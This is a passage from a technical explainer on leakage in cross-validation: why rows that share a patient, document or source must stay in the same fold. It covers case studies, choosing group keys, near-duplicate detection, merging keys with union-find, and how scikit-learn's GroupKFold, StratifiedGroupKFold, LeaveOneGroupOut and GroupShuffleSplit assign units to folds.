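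On new patients, the model did slightly worse than a constant guess. Other divisions of the 42 patients gave even lower values. Over five random divisions, the grouped R-squared was −0.259 when averaged over folds and −0.065 when pooled. The pooled gap was 0.171, with a 95% interval from 0.138 to 0.225. The model's average error over these divisions was 9.12 points on the rating scale, compared with 8.91 for always predicting the mean of the training patients.

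Age contributed more to the predictions than any acoustic feature. Datta and Miranda Soberanis infer that the random-fold model had largely learned to identify individual patients. But the model was linear, so it could only fit a trend across the patients' ages, and that trend evidently did not carry over to new patients.

This limitation probably kept the random-fold score low. With about 112 recordings of each test patient in the training data, a learner that could identify patients could approach an R-squared equal to the intraclass correlation, which would be high if each patient's severity changed little between recordings. Testing the random forest with random folds might have shown this, but the researchers tested it only with grouped folds, where its R-squared was −0.483. Like the nearest-neighbour rule in the earlier example, the forest may have matched new patients to training patients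 who happened to sound similar.

The pattern is similar for blood pressure, in a much larger sample. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict blood pressure from 30-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs). They had 124,427 recordings from 7,412 people, and each recording was paired with a blood pressure reading taken within three and a half minutes. Their models, all built from decision trees, used 278 ECG features, the person's age and the time between the two measurements. They trained separate models for men and for women, and separate models for all recordings and for only those with a normal rhythm.

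| Correlation between predicted and true pressure | Random folds | Grouped folds |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic (the peak of each heartbeat) | 0.56–0.61 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Diastolic (the low point between beats) | 0.63–0.65 | 0.37–0.38 |

The grouped models were barely useful, with an average error only 0.5 to 0.9 mmHg smaller than that of always guessing the training mean. The researchers concluded that blood pressure cannot be reliably estimated from the ECG. This contradicts several earlier studies, many of which had small samples or did not keep each person's data on one side of the split.

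The choice of folds could have changed whether a model was judged accurate enough for a medical device. One standard for blood pressure monitors allows a mean error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. For diastolic pressure in men with a normal rhythm, the standard deviation of the error was 9.60 mmHg with grouped folds and 7.99 mmHg with random folds. The mean error was close to zero both times, so the model would have met both limits only with random folds.

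However, more than the split changed in this comparison. For the grouped runs, Mousavi and colleagues used at most six recordings per person, so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They removed this cap for the random-fold runs, which increased the number of men's test recordings from 20,107 to 100,830. One person had 3,689 recordings. Removing the cap put more recordings of familiar people into the training data, and it gave the people with the most recordings more weight in the score. Both changes would tend to widen the gap. The larger training set may also have legitimately improved the models. Random folds with the cap in place would separate these effects, but the study has no such run.

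### Pages of the same document

Outside medicine, the most detailed earlier result comes from DocLayNet, the collection of annotated pages described above. Pfitzmann and colleagues trained the same network, a Mask R-CNN that draws and labels boxes on an image, with two different splits. Mean average precision was 72 out of 100 when they assigned whole documents to the training and test sets, and 84 when they assigned pages at random.

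| Page element | Random pages | Whole documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page footer | 89 | 62 | 27 |
| Page header | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Caption | 83 | 68 | 15 |
| Section header | 83 | 68 | 15 |
| Footnote | 84 | 71 | 13 |
| Picture | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| List item | 88 | 81 | 7 |
| Table | 89 | 82 | 7 |
| Text | 91 | 85 | 6 |
| Formula | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Title | 81 | 77 | 4 |

The researchers attribute the gap to the documents' individual styling, and the differences between elements fit that explanation. A footer usually repeats across pages, so the network can learn from one training page how to recognize it on the others. A document normally has only one title, so if its title page is in the test set, the remaining pages seldom contain another example to learn from.

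Page headers and footers do not account for the whole effect. When Pfitzmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with only pictures, section headers, list items, tables and text, the score was 78 when they split the data by whole documents and 87 when they split it by random pages.

The gap also changes how the network compares with people. Where several annotators had marked the same pages, their boxes agreed at a mean average precision of 82 to 83. A score of 84 would suggest that the network had reached human consistency, but its score on new documents was about ten points below the annotators' level of agreement.

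Five training runs on the full dataset produced an error bar of about one point, so chance variation in training cannot explain most of these gaps. That error bar does not cover the choice of test documents, and the two versions had to use different test pages. The result also comes from a single network. Even so, the 27-point gap for footers and the 4-point gap for titles are hard to attribute to a chance choice of test pages, because the gaps are larger for elements that repeat more often within a document.

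### Comparisons with little or no gap

Grouping made almost no difference in a study of language-model probes like Yen's. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 multi-step arithmetic problems, each with a clean version and at least one version with a wrong intermediate answer. They then used a probe to detect from the model's activations whether the text contained an error.

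The researchers tested five model configurations. The AUROC ranged from 0.991 to 0.997 with random folds balanced by label, and from 0.992 to 0.998 when all versions of a problem stayed in the same fold. No configuration's score changed by more than 0.003, and four of the five scored slightly higher with grouping. These differences are no larger than the variation between folds.

Recognising a problem would not help the probe predict a row's label, because every problem has rows with both labels. If anything, similar rows in the training data should push the probe towards the wrong answer, as they did in Yen's contrasting pairs, where random splitting lowered the score.

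The scores probably did not fall the way Yen's did, because the activations already separated the two labels almost perfectly. Yen's steep drop occurred at a layer with little usable information, where the strongest pattern to learn was the similarity between paired rows. A probe does not have to rely on that pattern when it can use a reliable signal. The straight line in the earlier interpolation example had no gap for the same reason.

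The result therefore gives no reason to skip grouping for probes in general. It also doesn't show how well the probe would do on a new type of problem. Goel and colleagues generated all 500 problems from 12 templates, so holding out one problem leaves, on average, dozens of others from the same template in the training data. They argue that the grouped test rules out memorised template structure, but testing that claim would require holding out whole templates.

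In one experiment, a probe was trained on four types of error, such as an answer ten times too large or one in the wrong unit, and tested on the fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever type was held out, and the average for each model was between 0.968 and 0.996. The probe therefore learned something that carried over between types, although some types were harder to detect without training examples.

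Two tests in an earlier study of Greek texts also seem to show no gap, though they used different sets of authors. In *BERT in Plutarch's Shadows*, Yamshchikov, Tikhonov and colleagues (2022) adapted the language model BERT to Ancient Greek and trained it to identify the author of a single sentence, choosing among 16 authors and a seventeenth class for everyone else. The model was right 80% of the time on randomly chosen test sentences.

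Sentences from the same work could fall on both sides of that split, so the researchers ran a second test with whole documents held out. Accuracy was 83.8%, which they took as further evidence that splitting by sentence was valid.

The second test, however, included only authors with several documents. Random guessing was right 6% of the time in the first test and 11.2% in the second, which corresponds to about 17 and nine classes. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, improved from 43% to 75.8%. Holding out whole documents cannot make a task that much easier, so most of the improvement must come from the change in authors.

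BERT improved by less than four points on this easier task, and its lead over naive Bayes shrank from 37 points to 8. BERT may have lost an advantage it had gained from familiar documents. The lead could also have shrunk because simple models and good ones score closer together on easier tasks. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The two splits are likely to give somewhat different scores on these texts, because none of the conditions that would remove the gap clearly holds. In a dataset labelled by author, the sentences of a document normally share one label. Names and subject matter can reveal which document a sentence comes from, and BERT is flexible enough to learn such clues. Measuring the gap would require scoring the same authors under both splits.

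### One grouped dataset out of 2,047

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) is the broadest recent study of leakage, but it contains very little evidence on grouped data, so it offers little basis for a typical figure. Roth ran 29 experiments on a collection of 2,047 public tabular datasets, though not every experiment used every dataset. Each experiment compared a correct procedure with one that contained a particular leak. Using test rows to rescale the features changed AUROC by less than 0.005, while picking the best of ten models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average.

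Roth tested grouped folds on only one dataset, a table for predicting clicks on advertisements. Random folds gave an AUROC about 0.01 higher than folds that kept all rows for the same advertisement together.

This effect is smaller than the 0.040 for picking the best model, but one dataset can't show that shared units matter less in general, and the effect may be unusually small in this one. Records that share an advertisement probably have less in common than records that share a patient, since whether someone clicks also depends on the person looking at the advertisement. Roth explains that most public datasets lose their identifier columns before release, so grouped folds can't be built, and expects larger effects in clinical and retail data with patient or customer numbers.

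The other experiments cannot show how much grouping changes the score, because their correct procedure used random folds. If a table contained several rows from the same patient, those rows could leak across the split in both of the procedures being compared, and the difference between the two scores would not reveal the leak. The study lists grouped data as an open question for this reason.

The average effect over many tables can also differ greatly from the effect on one dataset. Using the test labels to help choose features added only 0.001 to AUROC on average in Roth's ordinary tables, and 0.018 in tables with many features relative to rows. The third dataset in the Parkinson's audit has 22,277 gene-activity measurements from one blood sample from each of 59 people, so grouping by person changes nothing. Using everyone's diagnosis to choose 50 of those measurements before making the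 folds raised AUROC from 0.711 to 0.998.

Another experiment by Roth helps predict which models' scores shared units inflate most. Roth copied some of the test rows into the training data and compared six kinds of model. With 10% or 30% duplication, the standardised effect was smallest for naive Bayes and logistic regression, larger for random forests, and largest for nearest-neighbour rules and single decision trees. The difference in AUROC inflation between logistic regression and a decision tree grew from 0.011 with 5% duplication to 0.064 with 30%. Two scans of one patient are less alike than exact copies, but the ordering supports the earlier argument that flexible learners gain more from units they saw in training.

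## Deciding which rows must stay together

Grouped folds need a group key, the identifier the splitting code uses to keep rows together. Most datasets have several possible keys. Rows of scan data, for example, can be grouped by scan number, patient, scanner or hospital, and each choice would produce different folds and often a different score.

Which rows must stay together depends on where people will use the model. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued that the test data should have the same relationship to the training data as the data in actual use will. Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition states the same idea mathematically.

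### What will be new when the model is used

Which rows must stay together depends on whether the model will be used on new rows from units it was trained on, new units from the same site, or units from a new site, such as another hospital.

| | Only the rows are new | The units are new | The site is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh checker | An expert has marked half a mesh and the model finishes it. Hold out a region of each mesh. | The model checks a newly designed part. Hold out whole meshes. | Another manufacturer buys the model. Hold out whole manufacturers. |
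| Clinic | The model reads the next scan of a patient under care. Hold out each patient's latest scans. | The model screens people who walk in. Hold out whole patients. | Another hospital installs the model. Hold out whole hospitals. |
| Document parser | Staff have corrected ten pages of a report and the model does the rest. Hold out later pages of each report. | The model reads new reports from familiar publishers. Hold out whole documents. | The model reads reports from unfamiliar publishers. Hold out whole publishers. |

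The most obvious identifier can be the wrong grouping key. Suppose engineers revise a car door three times and save each mesh under a new file name. Grouping by file name may put the first two versions in the training set and the third in the test set. That is a fair test if the model will be used to check revisions of parts in the training data. If it will be used to check new designs, the grouping key should be the part number, which keeps all three versions together.

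Many models have more than one use. If 70% of a clinic's visits are from known patients, the analyst can estimate the error separately for known and new patients and weight each by its share of visits. With the errors from the earlier blood-pressure example, 1.125 for known patients and 2.0 for new ones, the expected error per visit is 0.7 × 1.125 + 0.3 × 2.0, or about 1.39. Reporting the two errors separately also lets a clinic with a different mix of patients estimate its own expected error.

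### The case for splitting by person

Saeb and colleagues studied predictions from phones and wearable sensors, which can collect hundreds of records per person. They called random folds "record-wise" and grouped folds "subject-wise", and argued that a tool for diagnosing new people needs subject-wise folds.

Their illustration has four people and one feature, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records, all at the same speed. With record-wise folds, the training data nearly always include other records at exactly the test speed, so the model scores 100%. With subject-wise folds, a rule that labels slow walkers as ill scores 50%, getting the fastest and slowest people right and the other two wrong. The nearest-neighbour rule from the four-patient table would get all four wrong,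 because each person is closest in speed to someone with the opposite diagnosis.

Saeb and colleagues then used real recordings of 30 people who carried a smartphone while doing six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Each of the 10,299 records summarised 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 features, and they trained a random forest to classify the activity. With record-wise folds, the error was about 2% regardless of how many people they included. With subject-wise folds, it was 27% for two people in two folds, 9% for 30 people in two folds and about 7% for 30 people in 30 folds.

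Everyone in these data did all six activities, so knowing who someone is does not reveal the label. The forest probably did better because its training data included examples of how that particular person walks or sits. Adding people narrowed the gap from 25 percentage points to about five, which is consistent with a model that interpolates.

They also simulated patients to measure the true error. Each feature combined an effect of the disease, an effect of the person and noise that differed between records. After cross-validation on 4 to 32 simulated people, they tested the trained forests on ten new people. The subject-wise error stayed close to the error on new people, and the record-wise error was far too low. The difference was largest with few people, because a forest can tell four people apart more easily than 32.

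Finally, they reviewed 62 studies that had used such sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 used record-wise folds. Among the 47 studies with usable figures, the median reported error was 5.6% for record-wise studies and 13% for subject-wise ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than scoring one model both ways, since the studies covered different diseases and sensors. The count is more informative, because it shows that 45% of the studies used a split that did not match their purpose. The two groups were cited about equally often, with medians of 9 and 10.5 citations.

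### Little's objections

The journal also published a discussion, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). It contains separate pieces by two of the paper's reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb and colleagues.

Little's main objection was that subject-wise folds can break cross-validation's assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. Suppose that records are independent draws from a mixture in which each person contributes a cluster of similar feature values. Random record-wise folds then satisfy the assumption, but subject-wise folds violate it because the test person's cluster is missing from the training data.

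Little supported the model with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, each person's values were distributed significantly differently from everyone else's. Successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06. He concluded that the records were clustered by person but effectively independent.

The argument holds if the future record comes from the same mixture, that is, from someone already in the data. A new patient adds a new cluster, so the mismatch between training and test data will also occur in actual use, and a split that removes it tests the model on an easier task.

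The correlation of 0.06 also does not rule out the kind of dependence that causes leakage. It measures whether a person's successive recordings move together around that person's average. In the earlier model of blood pressure, subtracting each patient's average removes the unit effect and leaves almost nothing but independent noise, so successive readings would be almost uncorrelated even with an intraclass correlation of 0.9.

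Little's second objection was that leaving out a person may remove part of the pattern the model needs to learn. The model would then underfit, and its low score would reflect poorer training data rather than the removal of a leak. This is partly true. In the activity data, moving from two folds to 30 raised the number of people in training from 15 to 29 and reduced the error from 9% to about 7%. But a model used on new patients will not have trained on their data, so the estimate should include any error this causes.

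In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) later tested whether underfitting could explain the gap. They shuffled the diagnoses among people, keeping one diagnosis for all of a person's records. They then split the records at random, trained a random forest and measured its AUROC, and repeated this 1,000 times. Any AUROC consistently above 0.5 must then come from the forest recognising people, as in Yagis and colleagues' later control with random diagnoses.

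For smartphone voice recordings from 22 men, half of them with Parkinson's disease, the shuffled scores centred on 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so it gave no evidence that the forest had learned anything about the disease. In a finger-tapping test, also with 22 men, the real score was higher than most of the shuffled ones, which suggests that the forest had learned some disease signal as well. The shuffled scores fell as the researchers included more people. They also found some underfitting with subject-wise splits, but concluded that it could not alone explain the gap.

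*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) gives a more direct demonstration, using brain recordings from a study of major depression. AUROC was 0.9996 when the researchers split short segments at random and 0.939 when they kept each person's segments together. They then trained a classifier only to recognise people, without showing it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of whoever it named. This reached an AUROC of 1.000 per person. The grouped score of 0.939 suggests that the recordings may also contain a real signal of depression.

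### What splitting by person cannot fix

As Little pointed out, grouped folds leave other problems in place. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can tell them apart by signs of age. Grouped folds will not expose this, because the same age difference appears in the training and test data. He worried that readers would trust such a result more because the researchers had followed the recommended procedure. He also warned that leaving out one person at a time gives an unstable estimate when the sample is small and people differ a lot.

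He suggested running both kinds of split and investigating any unexpected gap in scores as a sign of confounding. This takes little extra work and is often informative, although a small gap does not prove that the rows are independent.

Varoquaux agreed that changing the folds can measure a confounder's effect but cannot remove it. He still argued that when the clinical application is clear, the intended use should determine the split. If the model will be used on new patients, the expected error is an average over people, so all of a person's data belong on one side. If the model will already have been trained on the patient's data, the expected error is conditional on that person, and their data should appear on both sides.

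In their reply, Saeb and colleagues wrote that a small study with record-wise folds could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They conceded that subject-wise folds can also give results that are too optimistic. Developers who keep adjusting a model based on results from the same few people will gradually fit it to those people, even if no person ever appears on both sides of a split.

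Saeb and colleagues have the stronger case when a model will be used to diagnose new patients. Little's objections are good reasons to check for other confounders and recruit more people, but a random split is still not a fair test of such a model.

### Models for people already in the data

A personalised model learns from someone's past to predict their future, so leaving that person out would test the wrong thing. A random split is also wrong when the person's condition changes over time. If a patient has a scan every month from January to June, random folds may test the model on March after training it on February and April, even though the April scan would not exist yet in actual use. Saeb and colleagues pointed out in their reply that random folds let the model use later knowledge of the patient's condition.

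The solution is to split each person's rows by time, training on the earlier ones and testing on the later ones. The gap between training and test rows should match the intended use, so a model that predicts symptoms a month ahead should be tested on rows from about a month after its last training row. Random folds suited the first clinic in the four-patient example only because no patient's diagnosis changed.

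Some devices start with a general model and adapt it to each new user with a few labelled readings. To simulate this, the analyst can train on everyone else's data plus the test person's first few readings, then test on that person's later readings. Neither ordinary random folds nor fully grouped folds reproduce this setup.

### Units inside larger units

Units are often nested. Slices belong to a scan, scans to a patient and patients to a hospital. Pages belong to a document and documents to a publisher. The analyst should group rows at the highest level at which the model will be used on new units. Holding out a unit also holds out everything nested within it, such as all of a patient's scans and slices.

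Grouping rows at too fine a level still leaves some leakage. *Colon Tumor Discrimination* (2024) discusses this choice for a study where each patient could supply several tissue samples and each sample several measurements. Splitting by measurement can put the same sample in both training and test data. Splitting by sample prevents that, but the test patient's other samples may still be in training. If all of a patient's samples are healthy, a model that recognises the patient can label them correctly. The researchers call splitting by patient good practice, although splitting by measurement makes it easier to balance healthy and tumour samples in a small study.

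Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison at the hospital level in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of model to recognise heart conditions. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated how well the models would do on data from a new source. Holding out one source at a time gave estimates that had almost no bias but varied more.

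Repeated patients probably explain little of that overestimate. At Shandong Provincial Hospital, 22,334 patients supplied 23,274 recordings, so few of them could appear on both sides of a random split. Differences between the sources are a more likely cause. The Shandong patients had a mean age of 50, compared with 58 to 63 elsewhere, and the hospital used a different labelling standard.

Grouping rows at a higher level, such as by data source, can also make up for missing patient identifiers. Four of the five sources had no patient numbers, so Leinonen and colleagues could not have built folds by patient across the whole dataset. Holding out a whole source keeps its patients together, as long as no patient appears in two sources. The researchers merged databases with a shared origin, such as two from the same German institute, into one source.

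Grouping rows at a higher level than the intended use requires can make the performance estimate less reliable. Leaving out each of five hospitals in turn provides only five tests of performance at a new hospital, however many patients they have, and one unusual hospital can change the average considerably. Each training set also lacks a whole hospital's range of patients and equipment. If the model will serve only those five hospitals, folds by patient are the better choice, because leaving out whole hospitals will usually make the model look worse than it will be.

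### A femur study with 16 million elements

A study of thigh bones shows how to choose the grouping level for mesh data. In *Element-Wise Femoral Stress Prediction*, Sikha, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the stress throughout the upper femur during a sideways fall. The data came from 128 women, each with a mesh of 126,800 elements. With one row per element, that makes 16.2 million rows.

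Sikha and colleagues assigned 89 patients to training, 19 to validation (used to choose when to stop training) and 20 to testing. They did this before computing any features, so no patient had elements in more than one part. A random split of elements would have leaked information between neighbouring elements, as in the car-body meshes, but they did not run one, so we don't know how large the leak would have been.

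On the 20 test patients, the network's R-squared was 0.80. The researchers describe the roughly 2.5 million test elements as independent predictions, but elements from one bone are not independent. Their error bar does account for this, because they resampled whole patients rather than single elements, which gave a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.85. The interval reflects the choice of test patients but not the choice of training patients, because they did not retrain the network for each resample.

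All 128 meshes are deformed copies of one template, so a given element number refers to the same place in every femur. Sharing the template across the split is not a leak if the same software will build future patients' meshes, since those will use the template too. The shared template would matter if the network were used at a hospital that builds its meshes differently. The study tests the network only on new patients from one imaging centre, with one template and one kind of fall. Sikha and colleagues list the lack of tests on other scanners, mesh structures and loads as limitations.

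### Units that no column records

Sometimes rows come from the same source but the dataset has no identifier for it. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes a benchmark for library cataloguing made of documents written by language models. For the newer documents, a brief sets the subject, genre, audience and length, and several models each write a document from it. These documents have the same labels because the labels come from the brief.

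A pilot had 600 briefs with eight versions each. When Bommarito split the pilot by document, 598 of the 600 briefs had versions on both sides. Chance alone makes this almost inevitable, because if 60% of the documents go to training, the probability that all eight versions of a brief land on the same side is below 2%. Grouping by brief left no briefs divided.

Only part of the published benchmark has this protection. Of its 62,899 documents, 42,532 were written before the system began storing briefs, and these keep their original document-level split. Saving the brief's identifier when each document was written would have taken almost no effort.

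If nobody saved an identifier, the analyst can search for near-duplicates. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did this for a collection of Polish texts published between 1800 and 1918, most of them issues of newspapers and other periodicals. The same issue sometimes appeared under several library identifiers. Kocur divided each text into shingles, overlapping runs of five words, and measured the overlap between two texts by their Jaccard similarity:

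*J*(*A*, *B*) = shingles found in both / shingles found in either.

Comparing every pair among 298,102 documents would require about 44 billion calculations. A method called MinHash avoids this by reducing each document to a short list of numbers, here 64. The chance that two documents agree on any one number is equal to their Jaccard similarity *s*. Kocur divided the 64 numbers into eight bands of eight and compared only pairs that agreed on at least one whole band. A pair passes this filter with probability

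1 − (1 − *s*⁸)⁸,

which is 0.99 at a similarity of 0.9 but only 0.77 at 0.8, the threshold for a duplicate. The search led to the removal of 418 documents.

The Jaccard threshold was not enough to protect the test set. Kocur drew 2,944 documents for testing and calculated each one's containment, the share of its shingles that also appeared in the training texts. Containment can detect a short text copied inside a long one, even though the pair has a low Jaccard similarity because most of the long text is different. For 51 test documents, containment was at least 90%. These included copies of newspaper issues with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the threshold, and books that two libraries had scanned separately.

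Kocur moved every test document with a containment of 0.5 or more into the training data and measured again. The check needs repeating because a document moved to training may be a copy of one still in the test set. After three rounds, 180 documents had moved, 2,764 remained in the test set, and the highest remaining containment was 0.495.

Texts can share an origin even when the test does not flag them. Two editions of a book with different spelling may have few five-word runs in common, and Kocur notes that the test cannot detect them. Eight models writing from one brief can also produce texts with little shared wording, so a stored identifier is more reliable than a search for similar text.

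Duplicates can also arise during processing. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained probes to distinguish the internal activations of two versions of a language model. In a control where the two versions were trained further on random data with no meaningful difference between them, the AUROC was still close to 1. Zolfaghari found identical activation vectors on both sides of the split, which can arise when short or formulaic answers are each averaged into a single vector. Grouping by duplicate cluster removed this leak, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.99 to 1.00, so the duplicates could not explain the high score. Zolfaghari concluded that the additional training itself leaves a detectable trace.

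### Merging several keys into one

A dataset may need more than one grouping key. Pages from the same document should stay together, and so should near-identical pages from different documents. Most splitting code accepts only one group column, so the analyst has to combine the keys. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) did this to check for leakage in a test of software that detects malicious prompts. They linked rows that came from the same original prompt or belonged to the same cluster of near-duplicates, then made each connected set of rows one group.

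The six invented pages below show how it works.

| Row | Document | Duplicate cluster | Columns pasted together | Merged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | a | P-a | 1 |
| 2 | P | b | P-b | 1 |
| 3 | Q | b | Q-b | 1 |
| 4 | Q | c | Q-c | 1 |
| 5 | R | d | R-d | 2 |
| 6 | S | d | S-d | 2 |

Each row starts in its own group. The analyst first merges groups that share a document, which joins rows 1 and 2 (document P) and rows 3 and 4 (document Q). The analyst then does the same for duplicate clusters. Rows 2 and 3 are both in cluster b, so their groups merge into one that contains rows 1 to 4. Rows 5 and 6 join through cluster d. Two groups remain, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. The groups are the connected components of a graph in which each row is a point and a line connects any two rows that share a key. The usual algorithm for finding them is union-find.

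Rows 1 and 4 share neither a document nor a cluster, but they still have to stay together because any split that separated them would also separate rows 1 and 2, rows 2 and 3, or rows 3 and 4.

Pasting the two columns together gives six different values for the six rows, so grouping by the combined column is the same as using random folds. Missing values can instead make a group too large. If every page without a known document has the value "unknown", the code will put all of them in one group, so each of these pages needs its own placeholder.

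A merged key can only use links the analyst has found. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their search would miss heavily paraphrased prompts. They also point out that if no rows share a prompt or a duplicate cluster, every row forms its own group. Grouped and random folds are then equivalent, so similar scores are not evidence for or against leakage.

Grouping by too many keys can link the whole dataset into one group. Suppose the same eight models each wrote one document from every brief in the SHELF pilot. Linking documents that share a brief or a writing model would then put all 4,800 in one group, leaving nothing to split. If both the briefs and the writing models will be new in use, the analyst can hold out some of each. The test set for 120 held-out briefs and two held-out models is the 240 documents those models wrote from those briefs. The training set is the 2,880 documents that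 share neither a brief nor a model with the test set, and the other 1,680 go unused.

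## Assigning units to folds and training inside them

In the four-patient example, each patient formed a fold, so no assignment rule was needed. Most datasets have more units than folds, and the units differ in size, so the analyst needs a rule for assigning units to folds. The scikit-learn library, which calls units "groups", offers four standard procedures.

| Procedure | Test sets | When it fits |
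|---|---|---|
| GroupKFold | Each unit is tested once, and folds have similar numbers of rows | Labels are numeric, or every class occurs in most units |
| StratifiedGroupKFold | Each unit is tested once, and folds have similar shares of each class | A class is rare or confined to some of the units |
| LeaveOneGroupOut | Each unit is a test set of its own | There are few units, or each unit's own score matters, as with hospitals |
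| GroupShuffleSplit | Each test set is a new random draw of units | The analyst wants a single split into training and test data |

### GroupKFold: largest unit first

By default, GroupKFold tries to give every fold the same number of rows. According to scikit-learn's source code, it sorts the units from largest to smallest and puts each one in the fold that has the fewest rows so far. If two folds tie, it uses the first. Placing the small units last helps even out the differences left by the large ones.

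Suppose seven units, A to G, have 40, 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 rows, and the analyst wants three folds.

| Unit | Rows | Placed in | Fold 1 total | Fold 2 total | Fold 3 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Fold 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | Fold 2 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 20 | Fold 3 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | Fold 3 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| G | 10 | Fold 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 10 | Fold 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
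| E | 10 | Fold 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The folds end up with 50, 50 and 40 rows. No assignment could make them more even, because every unit's size is a multiple of 10 and 140 rows do not divide into three equal multiples of 10.

The rule doesn't always find the best assignment. With units of 30, 30, 20, 20 and 20 rows and two folds, it produces folds of 70 and 50, although putting the two largest units together would give 60 and 60. A difference like that seldom matters. One very large unit is a bigger problem, because it must stay in one fold. If unit A had 400 rows, one fold would hold at least 400 of the 500 rows, and the model tested on it would train on at most 100.

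The code takes units of equal size in reverse order of their identifiers, so D comes before C in the table, and G before F and E. Renaming the patients can therefore change the folds and the score, just as reordering people did for the Parkinson's voice recordings.

### StratifiedGroupKFold and a class found in two units

GroupKFold ignores the labels. Suppose that 10 of the 140 rows are positive, six in unit B and four in unit G. The table above puts both units in fold 2. When fold 2 is the test set, the model is trained without any positive rows. When fold 1 or fold 3 is the test set, there are no positive rows to test on. Cross-validation therefore can't measure how well the model detects the rare class.

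StratifiedGroupKFold tries to spread each class evenly across the folds. It first counts the rows of each class in every unit and sorts the units by how unequal those counts are, so that large units dominated by one class come first. Then it tries each unit in every fold. For each trial, it calculates what share of each class's rows every fold would hold, takes the standard deviation of those shares across the folds, and averages the result over the classes. The unit goes to the fold that gives the lowest average or, if folds tie, to the one with fewer rows.

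The order here is A, C, D, B, E, F, G. When the code reaches G, B's six positive rows are already in fold 2. Adding G to fold 2 would put all the positive rows there, and the folds' shares of those rows would have a standard deviation of 0.47. Adding G to fold 1 gives shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Fold 3 would be equally good, but the table below uses fold 1.

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 |
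|---|---|---|---|
| GroupKFold: units | A, F | B, E, G | C, D |
| Rows (positive) | 50 (0) | 50 (10) | 40 (0) |
| StratifiedGroupKFold: units | A, G | B, C | D, E, F |
| Rows (positive) | 50 (4) | 50 (6) | 40 (0) |

This is clearly better because two of the folds now test a model trained on positive rows from another unit. Fold 3 still has no positive rows. No assignment can put positive rows in every fold, because only two units contain them and each unit goes to exactly one fold. Recall and AUROC are undefined on fold 3 because both need at least one positive row.

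The analyst could use two folds instead, with B in one and G in the other. Each model would then learn the rare class from a single unit, so the scores would be little help in predicting performance on a new unit. To get a better estimate, the analyst needs more units with positive rows. More rows from B and G would not help much.

scikit-learn does not flag the problem. It warns when the rarest class has fewer rows than there are folds, but it does not check how many units those rows come from. With three folds, ten positive rows produce no warning even if they all come from one unit.

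A few very large units can make stratification impossible, in which case scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* gives a result close to *GroupKFold*'s, according to its reference page. The procedure can also miss a perfect balance that exists. The scikit-learn user guide recommends plain *GroupKFold* when all units have a similar mix of classes. *StratifiedGroupKFold* accepts only class labels, so it cannot balance a numeric label such as blood pressure unless the analyst first sorts the values into bands.

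The guide also describes stratification as a fix for the engineering problem of folds with a missing class. Stratification makes the folds more alike, which makes their scores more alike, so the spread between folds understates how uncertain the result is.

### LeaveOneGroupOut and GroupShuffleSplit

LeaveOneGroupOut is the library's name for leave-one-unit-out. Each fold holds one unit, so it needs no balancing rule. It trains on as many units as possible and gives a separate score for each one, which is useful when the units are five hospitals and someone will ask about each. However, it requires training one model per unit. For the 317 car-body meshes, that would mean 317 models, each trained on 316 meshes, while GroupKFold with five folds would need five models, each trained on about 254.

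GroupShuffleSplit draws a random set of units for testing and trains on the rest. The draws are independent, so some units may be tested several times and others never. The test size is a share of the units, not of the rows. With the seven units above and the default of 20%, the test set contains two units (1.4 rounded up), which can hold from 20 rows (14% of the data) to 70 rows (50%). Over five draws, any given unit has a 19% chance of never being tested, so the procedure can't guarantee an out-of-fold prediction for every row.

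It is mainly useful for setting aside one test set. The library's more familiar function for that, train_test_split, shuffles rows and cannot take a group key. Cross-validation with a plain number of folds, such as cv=5, also divides the data by row and ignores any group key, so analysts who supply one may wrongly believe that their folds are grouped.

### Repeating with new partitions

When there are few units, the score from a single partition can be too high or too low by chance, so analysts often repeat cross-validation with several partitions and average the results. Shuffling the rows gives a new partition each time with random folds, but not with GroupKFold, which by default assigns units to folds using only their sizes and identifiers. An analyst who shuffled the rows 100 times would get the same folds every time and might mistake the identical scores for evidence that the result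 is stable.

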